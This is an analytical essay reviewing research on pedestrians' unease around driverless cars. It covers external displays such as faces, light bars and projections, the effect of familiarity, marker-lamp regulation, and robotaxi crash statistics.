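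The low rating for the distracted driver is hard to explain if pedestrians are uneasy only because they lack signals from a driver, since he gave them as little information as the empty seat did. Participants may have thought that a computer was paying attention in the car with nobody in it, while the man looking at his phone might have been the only one driving. They may also have disliked him for neglecting his duty. Either way, the newspaper reader in the Gothenburg garage was probably a poor substitute for an empty seat.

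Twelve of the 20 participants believed that they were dealing with automated cars, and they set off about a quarter of a second later than the others. But nobody had assigned them this belief, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### A stop sign in America and India

*Assessing Pedestrians’ Perceptions and Willingness to Interact with Autonomous Vehicles* (Winter, Rice and colleagues, 2019) reports five online studies with 4,819 participants. Only the first three, with 1,595 participants, compared a car that had a human driver with one that didn't. Participants imagined standing at a four-way junction that they needed to cross. A car at right angles to them had already stopped at a stop sign and also needed to cross. Some participants read that the car had a licensed human driver, and others read that it was driverless. They then rated how willing they would be to cross, from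 −2 to 2.

Americans were clearly less willing to cross in front of the driverless car, and American women were the least willing. In the second and third studies, which included only Americans, the type of driver accounted for about 8% of the variation in answers. The car stood still and behaved identically in both versions, so its past movement can't explain the difference, though participants may have worried about when it would start again.

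For Indians, the type of driver made no significant difference. If people everywhere found the idea of an empty moving car unsettling, Indians should have been less willing too. Indians may expect less from human drivers, or those who do paid tasks online may be unusually comfortable with technology. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The third study showed Americans six faces, each expressing a basic emotion, and asked how strongly they felt like each one. Fear explained part of the difference between the two cars for both sexes. Happiness also explained part of it for women, who felt happier about the car with a driver. Winter and colleagues report no such role for anger, which one might expect if people felt snubbed. This is only weak evidence against the norm-violation view, because the imagined car had not yet done anything rude. None of the faces showed eeriness,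 so anyone who felt it may have picked fear as the nearest match.

*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (2025), a more recent survey of imagined crossings, also found pedestrians more cautious in front of automated cars, except in one scenario. It suggests that the exception may arise because people expect automated cars to obey traffic rules more strictly. If so, labelling a car as automated can make people bolder as well as more cautious.

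### Delivering pizza through traffic

People get bolder when they are sure the car will stop. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022), 36 people in Germany, with an average age of 25, delivered pizza across a busy street in virtual reality. They could jaywalk through a gap of about three seconds or wait until all the cars had passed. The first car after the gap was either automated or human-driven, and in half the trials participants could earn a bonus only by jaywalking.

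The researchers had told participants that automated cars would always stop, whereas human drivers might or might not respond to a hand signal. Half of the human drivers did respond. In a practice round, participants had also experienced being killed by a virtual car. The estimated probability of crossing was 73% in front of automated cars and 26% in front of human-driven ones.

Şahin and colleagues then compared only encounters with similar risk, excluding those in which participants had to step out without knowing whether the driver would stop. The probabilities were now 71% for automated cars and 72% for human-driven ones. The researchers conclude that people took advantage of the automated cars because doing so was safer, and that the automation itself made no difference.

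The first comparison is convincing, but the second is less so. The second comparison kept the encounters in which a driver had responded to a signal, and people who had just persuaded a driver to stop were likely to cross. The two groups of encounters were therefore no longer random samples. The experiment also didn't measure how uneasy people felt.

Participants reacted to other consequences too. The probability of crossing was 16% when a virtual police officer who might take away their points was standing nearby, compared with 38% when they were alone. This makes it more likely that they were weighing what they could gain or lose than showing contempt for the machines.

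### Less comfortable but readier to cross

The same label makes people less comfortable but readier to cross. The decision to cross depends mostly on how likely the car is to stop, while comfort also depends on what crossing feels like. Similarly, someone can be sure that the glass floor of a tall tower will hold and still feel uneasy stepping onto it.

In one example, Şahin and colleagues assign a value of 1 to walking while the car yields, −1 to waiting and −1,000 to being hit. If p is the probability that the car yields, walking is worth p − 1,000(1 − p) on average, which is better than waiting when p is above 99.8%.

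Suppose that crossing in front of a driverless car is unpleasant enough to halve the value of a successful crossing, from 1 to 0.5. The pedestrian then needs to be about 99.85% sure that the car will yield, which is barely more than she would need without the discomfort. If she is 99.9% sure that a robotaxi will yield and only 99% sure that a human driver will, she will cross in front of the robotaxi despite her discomfort and wait for the driver, who doesn't make her uneasy. These values are invented, but discomfort has little effect on how sure she needs to be whenever being hit is far worse than feeling uncomfortable.

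Something like this may have happened in *An empirical investigation of Pedestrians’ crossing behaviors and trust* (KC, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), in which 56 adults crossed fast main roads in virtual reality. The participants had more confidence in human-driven cars, but they rated automated cars as more predictable and reliable, waited less before crossing in front of them and crossed faster. The automated cars may also have driven more cautiously, since their passing times were longer and there were fewer crashes.

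The averages may also combine people who react differently. In *Wait or cross*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) cite an Australian study by Zhao and colleagues in which 493 people were more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated cars and thought them less dangerous. In Ye, Che and colleagues' own survey of 603 people, about convoys of automated trucks, those who trusted the trucks more also saw less risk in crossing. A town could therefore contain one group that steps out boldly and another that hangs back. However, Şahin and colleagues cite a virtual reality study of 180 people by Kalatian and Farooq in which pedestrians waited longer in front of automated vehicles. Şahin and colleagues suggest that the vehicles were new to those participants, while participants in their own study already knew that the cars would always stop.

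### What a label cannot explain

Participants in the Canadian experiment saw ordinary cars, so they can't have been reacting to an odd-looking vehicle or a steering wheel turning by itself. But the label "self-driving" could still have lowered their ratings, for example because they distrusted the software, found the idea of a car without a driver eerie or felt that a person ought to be in charge. The survey's definition specified that the technology carries out all the driving tasks, but not whether anyone was on board, so some participants may have imagined an empty car and others an occupied one.

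Their comments don't settle the matter. *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2023), a report on the same project, quotes one person who wrote "I find them scary" and another who had heard that the cars don't recognise people of colour as people. The second comment is clearly about the software, but the first could be about almost anything. A large majority wanted a human "driver" on board. This could reflect a norm that somebody should be in charge, but one of them gave a safety reason, wanting someone there to take over in an emergency.

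The best hint of a norm comes from *Rules versus risk* (Bardutz, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024), which analysed written comments from a survey that used the same deception. When people thought a car was self-driving, they wrote more about keeping strictly to the rules and about the pedestrian's duty to be careful and predictable, and less about reducing risk, than when they thought a human was driving. If the label only made the car seem more dangerous, one would expect the opposite. But the norms in these comments are mostly traffic rules and pedestrians' duties, so they provide little evidence about whether people expect courtesy from the car.

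Stated enthusiasm for self-driving cars was not much help either, since it correlated only weakly (0.1) with autonomy bias. Men were more enthusiastic than women but rated the supposedly self-driving cars more harshly once other factors were taken into account. Gill and colleagues suggest that men may hold the cars to a higher standard. They also interpret the weak correlation as a sign that autonomy bias is partly unconscious, but the estimates for each person were so imprecise that the correlation would have been weak anyway.

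### Four descriptions of one car

Researchers could extend the test with the blacked-out car by describing the car in more than two ways. People in virtual reality headsets would cross in front of it, and it would always move identically. The researchers would tell some of them that an ordinary driver was at the wheel, as a baseline, and give each of the others one of four descriptions. The possible causes predict different patterns of extra unease:

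| What people hear about the car | Distrust of software | Eeriness of an empty car | Norm that somebody is in charge | Norm of acknowledging people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, but a person is steering it from an office and can't see pedestrians' faces | Little | High | Little | High |
| Drives itself, with a supervisor on board who never looks at pedestrians | Some | Little | Little | High |
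| Drives itself with nobody on board | High | High | High | High |
| The same, with convincing evidence that it is safer than human drivers | Little | High | High | High |

Participants would also say how sure they were that the car would stop, how eerie it felt and whether anyone had behaved badly towards them. The first answer would show whether the evidence of safety had convinced them, so researchers could tell people who objected to an empty car on principle from people who didn't believe the evidence.

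The descriptions aren't perfect. A remote driver might worry people because the connection could fail, and a supervisor who never looks at pedestrians might seem negligent, like the man on his phone in Leeds. The experiment would also have to be large, because the effect in British Columbia was small even with two labels, and the differences between four descriptions could easily be smaller.

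## Whether faces, eyes, lights or motion can put pedestrians at ease

Manufacturers have to decide what to put on the outside of a driverless car before researchers have agreed on why it unsettles people. If the social explanation is right, the car should have eyes or a face to acknowledge pedestrians and perhaps thank them. If the uncanny explanation is right, it should look like a plain machine, with nothing that hints at a mind. If pedestrians lack the signals a driver would give, the car needs lights or text to show that it has detected them and what it will do next. If the trouble is how the car moves, engineers can leave off the display and work on the braking.

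Researchers have tested versions of all four designs on pedestrians, but they have mostly measured whether people understood or trusted a display, which isn't quite the same as whether it made them less uneasy.

### A smiling car in Nottingham

The most useful street trial took place on the University of Nottingham's campus. Large, Hallewell and colleagues (2023), in *I, AV*, published the first results, and Large and colleagues added a survey in 2025. A driver dressed as a car seat drove an electric Nissan Leaf round a circuit with three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point, and gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. A second researcher sat in the back in full view, like a robotaxi passenger, and changed the display by pressing buttons. The car had one of three displays, or none:

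- The face appeared on a panel of lights on the bonnet and had eyes, eyebrows and a mouth. Its eyes moved from side to side until somebody was waiting to cross, then stopped on that side. The face smiled, and a speech bubble read "I am giving way".
- The abstract eye was a patch of light that moved along a strip above the windscreen. It shrank like a pupil when somebody was waiting, then blinked to show that the car was giving way. (The blinks spelled "I, AV" in Morse code, which presumably escaped most pedestrians.)
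- The car icon appeared on the bonnet panel with the words "giving way", while the moving light above the windscreen showed which side the pedestrian was on.

The researchers filmed 520 pedestrians and received 64 survey responses. Nearly everyone crossed in front of the car regardless of what it displayed, and more than 80% kept their pace in every condition.

| Display | Pedestrians filmed | Average crossing time | Average glance | Gestures per 100 pedestrians | Trusted the message |
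|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 276 | 8.5 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 9.1 | 12 of 23 |
| Car icon | 71 | 8.0 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 18.3 | 16 of 23 |
| Abstract eye | 74 | Not given | 1.9 seconds | 21.6 | 5 of 18 |
| None | 99 | 7.6 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 9.1 | Not applicable |

People looked longest at the face, and some smiled or laughed at it, but fewer trusted its message than trusted the car icon's. Large and colleagues write that the face earned the highest ratings for trust, which doesn't match their own survey counts. The gap was four people, which could easily be chance, so the safest reading is that the face drew a lot of extra attention but no measurable extra trust. People liked the face slightly more (4.1 out of 5, against 3.7 for the icon and 3.6 for the abstract eye), but these differences weren't significant either.

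The extra attention is a drawback if it keeps people in the road for almost a second longer, watching a cartoon instead of the next lane. People walk more slowly in a crowd, though, and that may explain the slower crossings. Each display was filmed for about half an hour, yet the camera recorded nearly four times as many people with the face as with the icon, so the campus was evidently busier when the face was on display.

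The abstract eye did badly, and 15 of the 18 people who answered questions about it found it unclear. This is limited evidence about human likeness, because the abstract eye was also the only display without words and the only one that didn't use the bonnet. People may just have trusted the words "giving way", whether they appeared with a face or an icon.

The finding that best supports the motion view is that the displays mattered little. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, only 17 had noticed a display before they decided, and only 10 said it had influenced them. When the researchers asked for the most important piece of information, about 80% of the answers were the car's speed, distance or position. Yet people seem to want displays more than they use them. When asked what a future automated vehicle should communicate, respondents mostly gave answers like hand signals,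 lights and sounds.

### Forty-seven thank-yous

The cameras also recorded 63 hand gestures. Pedestrians seemed to be thanking the car in 47 of them, showing that they wanted to cross in nine, and addressing a driver directly in seven.

Some of the people who waved were probably thanking a car they believed to be empty, since 33 of the 64 survey respondents thought the car was driving itself and another 20 weren't sure. But the researchers couldn't match survey answers to people on film, so they don't know what any particular waver believed. They suggest that some were responding instinctively, as though a driver were there. Some could also have been waving at the researcher in the back seat.

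If a face makes a car more of a social presence, pedestrians should wave at it more. The car with a face got no more waves than the car with no display, and about half as many per pedestrian as the cars with the two less human displays. This is only weak evidence against the social explanation, because one person often waves on behalf of a whole group, and the car with a face drove among the biggest crowds.

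### Happy eyes and sad eyes

In *The Role of Emotional Expressions by Autonomous Agents in Road-Sharing*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) went further by giving a car eyes that expressed emotions. They showed four animated scenes to 106 people online and 24 in virtual reality. The eyes looked happy after a pedestrian let the car go first, sad when two people chatting on a narrow path blocked its way, angry when somebody obstructed it on purpose, and afraid when a skateboarder suddenly came out in front of it.

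Everyone online and all but one person in virtual reality recognised the happy eyes, and more than 90% of each group recognised the angry ones. Fewer people recognised fear (75% online and 67% in virtual reality). Only 60% of the online group recognised sadness, compared with 92% in virtual reality. Happiness was easier to identify because it was the only clearly positive emotion on the list.

In both groups, 46% of participants said that the happy eyes returned the pedestrian's favour, and some compared them to "saying 'thank you'". This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a car can thank people. Many people can evidently recognise thanks in a display without an explanation, which weakens the claim that a car with nobody in it can't follow that norm. The study doesn't show that thanks put anyone at ease, because participants were watching somebody else's encounter, and the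 researchers didn't measure comfort or include a version without an expression for comparison.

Nearly all the objections to the other emotions came from the people in virtual reality. They worried that sad eyes would make pedestrians feel blamed and that angry ones might suggest the car meant harm. Some thought emotions made the car look less professional. Two pointed out that anyone who taunts a car would enjoy getting a reaction.

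### Coloured light on the road

A car can also project its signals onto the road. *Designing for Projection-based Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2024) tested this with 18 people in Sydney, who stood at a marked crossing at dusk in virtual reality. The approaching car projected a red wave pattern ahead of it while moving, changed to yellow as it slowed down, and projected green stripes across the road once it had stopped. Seventeen participants linked the colour changes to changes in the car's behaviour.

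Participants were less sure whom the colours were for. Red on the road could mean that the pedestrian should stop or that the car wasn't going to stop. One participant said that a traffic light is usually for the driver, and another thought the whole projection was the car's normal lighting. British guidance avoids part of this problem by advising drivers not to wave people across. The Nottingham displays followed this guidance and showed what the car was doing, without inviting anyone to cross.

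Some participants in Sydney felt that the car was giving them orders, and one disliked it "commanding me to do things". Two complained that there was "no negotiation", and a third stepped forward to show that she wanted to cross and wondered why the light didn't turn green. These people had plenty of information about the car's intent and still wanted it to respond to them. That favours the norm of mutual adjustment over the information view, but only weakly, because it comes from three or four people out of 18.

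### A jingle and a bell

In *Designing Robot Sound-In-Interaction*, Pelikan and Jung (2023) tested sounds on self-driving shuttle buses in ordinary traffic in Linköping, Sweden. The buses braked, sometimes harshly, whenever cyclists or pedestrians came too close. A researcher or the safety driver on board decided when to play one of 12 sounds through a speaker taped to the front. Low hums were hard to hear over the traffic, and an "ahem" wasn't very effective.

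The tune of "The Wheels on the Bus" worked much better. In one clip, three cyclists moved aside well before the bus reached them, two of them waved, and one called it cute. Elsewhere, a child got off a bike and danced. Pelikan and Jung think people knew how to treat the unfamiliar vehicle because the tune reminded them of the ice cream vans that drive slowly round Swedish neighbourhoods.

A repeated bell had a different effect. Three pedestrians in the way of the bus moved a step or two each time it rang, until the bus could pass. This helps the bus get through, but pedestrians have to do all the adjusting.

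The smiles are good evidence that a sound can make an encounter friendlier, but weaker evidence about driverless cars, because the cyclists' greeting reached a safety driver, who waved back. Also, Pelikan and Jung studied what people did, not how they felt.

### A signal for somebody else

Most trials put one pedestrian in front of one car. On a real street several people may be waiting, and a light on the bumper looks the same to all of them. Suppose a car stops for a woman at the kerb and its light shows that it is yielding. A man a few metres further along may think the light is meant for him. If the woman crosses quickly and the car's software hasn't registered that he wants to cross, the car may set off as he steps out. A human driver can also fail to notice him, but he has some chance of seeing that the driver is looking at the woman.

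In *You'll Never Walk Alone*, Alam, Dey and colleagues (2025) added a second pedestrian to the experiment. Fifty people in virtual reality headsets stood at the kerb of a residential street with a life-sized virtual person 2 to 10 metres away. An automated car approached at 50 km/h and either kept going or stopped three metres short of whichever pedestrian was nearer. In half the trials, the car had a cyan light bar on its front bumper, which glowed steadily and switched to an inward wiping pattern when the car began to brake. Participants held down a trigger while crossing felt unsafe.

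On a scale from 0 to 100, perceived risk averaged 27.0 when the car stopped and 37.7 when it didn't. The light bar lowered it from 34.2 to 30.6 overall. The light made little difference when the car kept going, so it must have lowered perceived risk by about 7 points when the car stopped. Participants rated their understanding of the car's intention at 79 with the light and 57 without it. These results are good support for the information view, and they also show that people gave priority to the car's movement. Afterwards, 14 of 49 participants described watching for signs of slowing, while 11 said the light had helped.

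More worryingly, when the car stopped, people who stood second in its path felt, if anything, slightly safer than people who stood first, even though it had not stopped for them. They rated the risk at 25.6, compared with 28.4 for those who stood first. They had some reason to feel safer, as they were further from the car and could see the other pedestrian in front of them. But Alam and colleagues didn't ask whom people thought the car was yielding to, and these averages combine trials with and without the light, so the results don't show whether the light misled them. The virtual pedestrian also never moved, so the study didn't test the dangerous case where one person crosses and another follows.

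Eyes can be directed at a particular person. When people were waiting on both sides in Nottingham, the face turned to each side in turn, so each person spent part of the time watching it look at someone else. Large and colleagues fairly reply that critics seldom hold this against human drivers, who can't look both ways at once either. The jingle in Linköping avoided this problem because it was meant for everyone in earshot, and several groups responded to it one after another. But a shared signal only works for a message that is true for everybody, such as that a slow bus is coming.

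### False reassurance, clutter and rival codes

A display can't be more reliable than the sensors behind it. In one of the Sydney scenes, the car stopped for the participant and then lost track of them mid-crossing. Participants were most certain that the car was aware of them when it stopped, and one reasoned, "The car stopped so it must have noticed I am here". Any stop can give this false reassurance, but green stripes across the road are a stronger invitation to cross. Even a correct signal applies only to the car that gives it, and another may be coming in the next lane.

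Participants in Alam and colleagues' study didn't trust the light over what they saw the car doing. This is encouraging, but the light always matched the car's behaviour. A fair test of false reassurance would let people get used to a reliable light over many crossings and then have it fail.

Clutter is a smaller objection for now, because most streets have few such cars. A bus's nursery tune would stop being charming if a dozen buses played it at the same junction. Chinese road users have already complained that turquoise lights on self-driving cars are too bright, and that some sit at eye level and distract drivers, according to Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026).

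The trials also lacked a common signal to show that a car was giving way. One team used a blinking light, another an inward wipe and a third green stripes. Participants had to learn only one code, in one afternoon. A pedestrian in a city with three robotaxi companies might have to learn all three, and a visitor would not know any of them.

### What a face promises

A smile suggests that somebody is pleased to see you. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose that artificial entities should elicit emotional reactions that "appropriately reflect the entities' capacities and moral status". Their policy is about users, but it applies easily to pedestrians. One of Wang and colleagues' participants thought the sad-eyed car was "vulnerable" because it had no driver to alert the people blocking it. If a robotaxi has no feelings, people who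 pity it are mistaken, and its designers caused the mistake.

Other participants, though, said that the eyes conveyed the car's attitude, not actual emotions. The more practical danger is that a face will disappoint pedestrians. A pedestrian who sees one may expect to be able to catch its eye, argue with it or get an apology. If the display can only smile and announce "I am giving way", she will be disappointed the first time something goes wrong.

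*The Moral Uncanny Valley*, a paper in Philosophy & Technology, argues for keeping some of the discomfort. Mori advised designers to avoid the uncanny valley by making robots look less human. The paper describes a moral version of the valley, which machines enter when they imitate human moral behaviour somewhat but not well enough, and argues that leaving them there has advantages. People who are too comfortable around machines may wrongly credit them with moral agency, responsibility, or interests that others can violate. A little "discomfort by design" could guard against these mistakes.

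Some evidence supports the worry about responsibility. Large and colleagues describe an experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which people inside a self-driving car blamed it less for an accident if it had a name, a gender and a human voice. If a friendly manner reduces the blame people place on the car, it may also reduce the blame they place on the company. On this argument, the slight unease a pedestrian feels at the empty seat is useful because it reminds her that nobody in the car is being kind to her, and that she should direct any complaint to the operator.

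This is a good reason not to paint a smile on a robotaxi, but a much weaker reason to leave pedestrians uneasy on purpose. Pedestrians never chose to deal with the car, and one who hesitates in the road out of unease is in more danger than one who overestimates the software. Unease also doesn't help her know whom to hold responsible. A company name and phone number on the door would do that without frightening anyone.

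### What the cars carry in 2026

Operators and regulators have shown little interest in faces. In 2024 Waymo began using its cars' roof displays to show pedestrians when a car was yielding, which is close to what the information view recommends. Carmakers have mostly chosen plain turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. Carscoops credits the Chinese company Li Auto with fitting them first, in 2022. Mercedes followed a year later, and by 2026 most new Chinese cars with self-driving technology had them. Then China's industry ministry reportedly ordered companies to stop fitting them to passenger cars, because a national standard in force since 2020 allows only white, yellow, amber and red lights. The ministry still has to decide what to do about the hundreds of thousands of cars on the road that already have them.

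The United States is moving the other way. In October its road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed letting carmakers fit steady cyan lamps that come on only when no human has to watch the road, according to Potter in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. The lamps would be optional, and the rule isn't final. The proposal would also do away with unnecessary manual controls, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*. This change could matter more to the uncanny explanation than the lamps, because carmakers could more easily sell cars without a steering wheel, and pedestrians wouldn't see one turning by itself in those cars.

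The United Nations body that sets vehicle rules for many other countries hasn't decided whether driverless cars should have marker lamps. Its lighting group decided in April to keep discussing them, according to UNECE's *Lighting and Light-signalling* (2026). In June, a draft from GTB, an international group of lighting experts, would have required blue-green lamps at the front and rear. By September, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026) set requirements only for vehicles that have the lamps, and tentatively left countries free to ban them.

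All these lamps show that a car is driving itself, but none shows whether it has detected anybody or is going to stop. UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a proposal to the UN task force, expresses the hope that they will improve social acceptance. One reason to doubt this is that people in British Columbia rated the same encounters as slightly less comfortable when they believed that the car was driving itself, which is what a marker lamp indicates. The light bar in Alam and colleagues' experiment probably helped because its pattern changed when the car began to yield, but the proposal rules out flashing and any change in brightness except dimming at night.

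A manufacturer could add a second display for that purpose, but may not get permission. UNECE reports that members of the UN lighting group have proposed banning, with a few exceptions, any device that the lighting rules don't explicitly mention. The ban would presumably cover a smiling face.

None of the trials measured eeriness or affront directly, so they test each design better than they test the explanation behind it:

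| Explanation | Recommended design | Best trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car breaks social norms | Eyes or a face that acknowledge and thank people | Large and colleagues: a smiling face on the bonnet | Longest looks and slower crossings, with no clear gain in trust |
| The car is uncanny | A plain machine with no hint of a mind | Large and colleagues: a car icon compared with the face | 16 of 23 trusted the icon and 12 of 23 the face, which could be chance |
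| Pedestrians miss the driver's signals | Lights that show awareness and intent | Alam and colleagues: a light bar that changed when the car yielded | Better understanding, and lower perceived risk when the car stopped |
| The car moves oddly | Early, clear braking and no display | Large and colleagues: a gently driven car with no display | Nearly everyone crossed in front of it, but there was no badly driven car for comparison |

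## Familiarity and public acceptance of robotaxis

Most of the evidence so far comes from first encounters. The people who met the disguised Volkswagen at Stanford had probably never crossed in front of a driverless car before, and virtual reality experiments seldom last longer than an afternoon. A San Francisco resident may pass several robotaxis on a short errand. If the unease wears off within a few weeks, companies and cities can largely wait it out.

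### "A little unsettling" at first

For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 people who shared the road with driverless cars in American cities as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers. Of those who said how often they met the cars on foot, about three-quarters did so at least once a week.

Some people had got used to robotaxis. "At first, it was a little unsettling", said one, who minded less with each encounter. Another no longer distinguished between a robotaxi and a regular driver and had stopped worrying about crossing in front of one, even though a turning car hadn't slowed down for them while they were jogging about a month earlier.

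Others were still wary. Twenty-five people said they felt unsafe, or less safe than around human drivers, while 20 said they felt safe or safer. Nineteen said they were more cautious near the cars, and 17 said they waited for the car to go first. One said of a driverless car, "I probably won't cross in front of it".

These counts are the number of people who raised each topic, not votes, and the same person can appear on both sides. Some participants were talking about cars with a safety operator on board or Teslas with a human driver.

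Nordhoff and colleagues found that people who mentioned being familiar with robotaxis were more likely to call them reliable, and also more likely to report that they stopped suddenly. Getting used to a robotaxi may therefore partly mean learning its faults. But the researchers looked for correlations among dozens of themes in only 52 interviews, and some would have appeared by chance.

### Twenty minutes at a crossing in China

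*The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured people before and after they encountered the cars. The 33 participants, who lived near a robotaxi zone in China, spent 20 minutes walking back and forth over a 15-metre zebra crossing without traffic lights. Commercial robotaxis passed in the ordinary traffic, and a car supplied by Pony AI drove through repeatedly. The researchers told participants that this car was fully unmanned, although it had a safety driver in the front, who never intervened.

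Chang and colleagues report that trust in the cars rose after the crossings, most of all among people who scored high on a seven-point scale of how they felt about dealing with such cars as pedestrians. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.69 points more trust before the crossings and 0.82 points more afterwards, on a six-point trust scale. The researchers think experience strengthened the impression people had arrived with. However, participants filled in the seven-point scale after the crossings, so the crossings may have shaped those ratings as well as the later trust scores.

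It is hard to say how much trust a typical participant gained, because the paper doesn't give the averages before and after, and time alone had no significant effect in the final statistical model (p = .2). Participants also knew they were in an experiment, 31 of the 33 were under 35, and the cars always behaved safely. Most importantly, the researchers measured trust rather than eeriness, and 20 minutes would be too short to show that an eerie feeling had worn off.

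Teaching people about driverless cars may have a different effect from letting them get used to the cars. Nordhoff and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and colleagues (2024) in which fewer people crossed in front of a car with an external display after formal instruction. Even then, they crossed more often when the car had a display than when it didn't. The instruction may have made people less inclined to treat the display as a guarantee that crossing was safe, which would be useful but wouldn't make them more comfortable.

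### What ought to fade and what ought not to

How months of uneventful encounters should affect the unease depends on what causes it. If a steering wheel that turns by itself is uncanny because it contradicts a deep belief, people should eventually lose that belief, and children who grow up with robotaxis may never acquire it. Creepiness should fade too, once pedestrians learn that a car edging towards them is harmless.

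People who miss getting signals from a driver can learn to manage without them. One resident still sought eye contact with human drivers but had stopped seeking it with driverless cars, having ridden in so many that they felt certain the cars would stop. People can also get used to the cars' odd movements, but only until a software update changes them.

People will probably stay irritated by a broken norm however often they see it broken. A neighbour who never says good morning seems just as rude the hundredth time. If driverless cars unsettle people by failing to acknowledge them or answer for mistakes, familiarity probably won't help much unless the norm itself changes. Norms can change, as they did with lifts, which used to have attendants and which hardly anyone now thinks should have them.

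That exception makes the norm-violation view hard to test, because the view is now consistent with both unease that fades and unease that lasts. Researchers would have to ask residents repeatedly whether they feel uneasy and whether they believe somebody should be in charge of the car. If the unease faded but the belief remained, the norm violation probably wasn't what had bothered them.

The interviews contain a little evidence both that people expect driverless cars to adjust to others on the road and that they don't. One person called the cars "very self-centered" because they keep to their own speed whatever everybody else is doing. Another found it hard to be angry with a car because "there's nothing to get angry at", which suggests that this expectation may no longer have applied. Ten people said that they or others got less angry around driverless cars, and 17 described more anger,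 often when a car was stuck or hesitating.

Residents seem to remain annoyed mostly by how the cars drive. The themes that at least five people raised include doubts about being noticed, but not a lack of thanks. Twenty people said they couldn't tell whether a car had detected or acknowledged them, which could reflect a need for manners or for information.

### The people who take another street

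Residents who have adapted to robotaxis may differ from those who haven't. Nordhoff and colleagues excluded people who never encountered the cars. Seven participants were recruited from a Reddit forum about self-driving cars, and two more through those seven. Of all participants who reported their education, 82% had a university degree.

People who strongly dislike robotaxis may take quieter streets and so won't appear in field studies. A few interviewees may have done this, since 14 mentioned resisting the cars, a category in which the researchers included changing direction to avoid one. If the most uneasy people avoid the cars in this way, the remaining pedestrians will look calmer every year even if nobody's feelings change.

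Following the same people over time, ideally from before the first cars arrive, would solve the problem. Nobody seems to have done this yet. American cities where Waymo has not yet launched would be good places to try it.

### Nobody asked the pedestrian

A passenger who finds a robotaxi creepy can call another taxi, but pedestrians have to share the street with the cars and get no ride in return. One might conclude that companies need bystanders' consent before they put the cars on the road.

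Requiring every pedestrian's consent asks too much. Pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, and if each had a veto, no city would have buses. But people who bear a risk or nuisance they didn't choose are owed a good reason for it, somewhere to complain and some say over the terms. On this weaker view, pedestrians' unease counts against robotaxis but doesn't automatically outweigh the benefits.

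Driverless cars have some benefits for bystanders too. Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed a cyclist who wished there were more driverless cars, and who looked forward to not having to trust that a human driver wouldn't crash into them. This cyclist saw human drivers, rather than driverless cars, as imposed without consent.

### Jobs, privacy and a plastic bag

Unease at crossings is only one reason to oppose robotaxis, and probably not the main one. UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes an analysis of answers from 4,631 American adults. About 85% expected widespread driverless cars to cost ride-hailing and delivery drivers their jobs. More than 46% thought the cars would widen the gap between rich and poor, and about 6% thought they would narrow it. More than 62% probably or definitely wouldn't want to ride in one.

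The Pew Research Center collected these answers in November 2021, when few Americans lived near a driverless car, so most respondents can't have been reacting to their own encounters with one as pedestrians. The figures are therefore a poor guide to opinion in 2026 in a city where Waymos are common. They also concern riding in driverless cars and the economy, so they are weak evidence of how people feel when they walk past one.

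The analysis also shows that people can be comfortable with the cars and still worry about their effects. Richer and better-educated respondents were more willing to ride in them but also more likely to expect them to harm jobs and equality. Manufacturers would still face these objections even if pedestrians no longer found the cars unsettling.

People who live among the cars and write to the press about them have a longer list of complaints. Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* names driving performance, data privacy and jobs as the concerns behind local resistance. One reader, while walking a dog, saw a Waymo that would not drive through a plastic bag blowing in the wind and held up traffic for a whole cycle of the lights. The reader called this a favourite. Another, who had been cycling to Golden Gate Park, thought a Waymo would have hit him if he hadn't been so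 alert. Neither mentioned being unsettled by the empty driver's seat or the lack of a nod from a driver. But people seldom write to the press about feeling slightly uneasy at a crossing, so letters like these tend to miss that reaction.

### Seven crashes in 271 million miles

The safety record of robotaxis should considerably reduce people's fear of them. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, regardless of who was at fault. It estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 93%.

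Waymo does the calculation itself, but it uses crash reports it must file with the federal government and publishes enough detail for others to check. The human figure comes from police records, plus a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without this correction, the expected number would fall to about 63 and the reduction to 89%. Luck could also have affected a number as small as seven, but even 14 crashes would have been 85% fewer than expected. According to Waymo, an earlier peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* found a 92% reduction over 56.7 million miles.

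The best outside check is less favorable to Waymo but supports the same conclusion. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read descriptions of crashes involving driverless cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers'. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles.

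This figure covers crashes of every kind, so it can't confirm the number for pedestrians. It also varies between cities, with a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). On Waymo's own page, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the cities listed, with 90% fewer injury crashes. Both results can be right, because the first includes crashes that caused only minor damage, while the second counts only those in which somebody was hurt.

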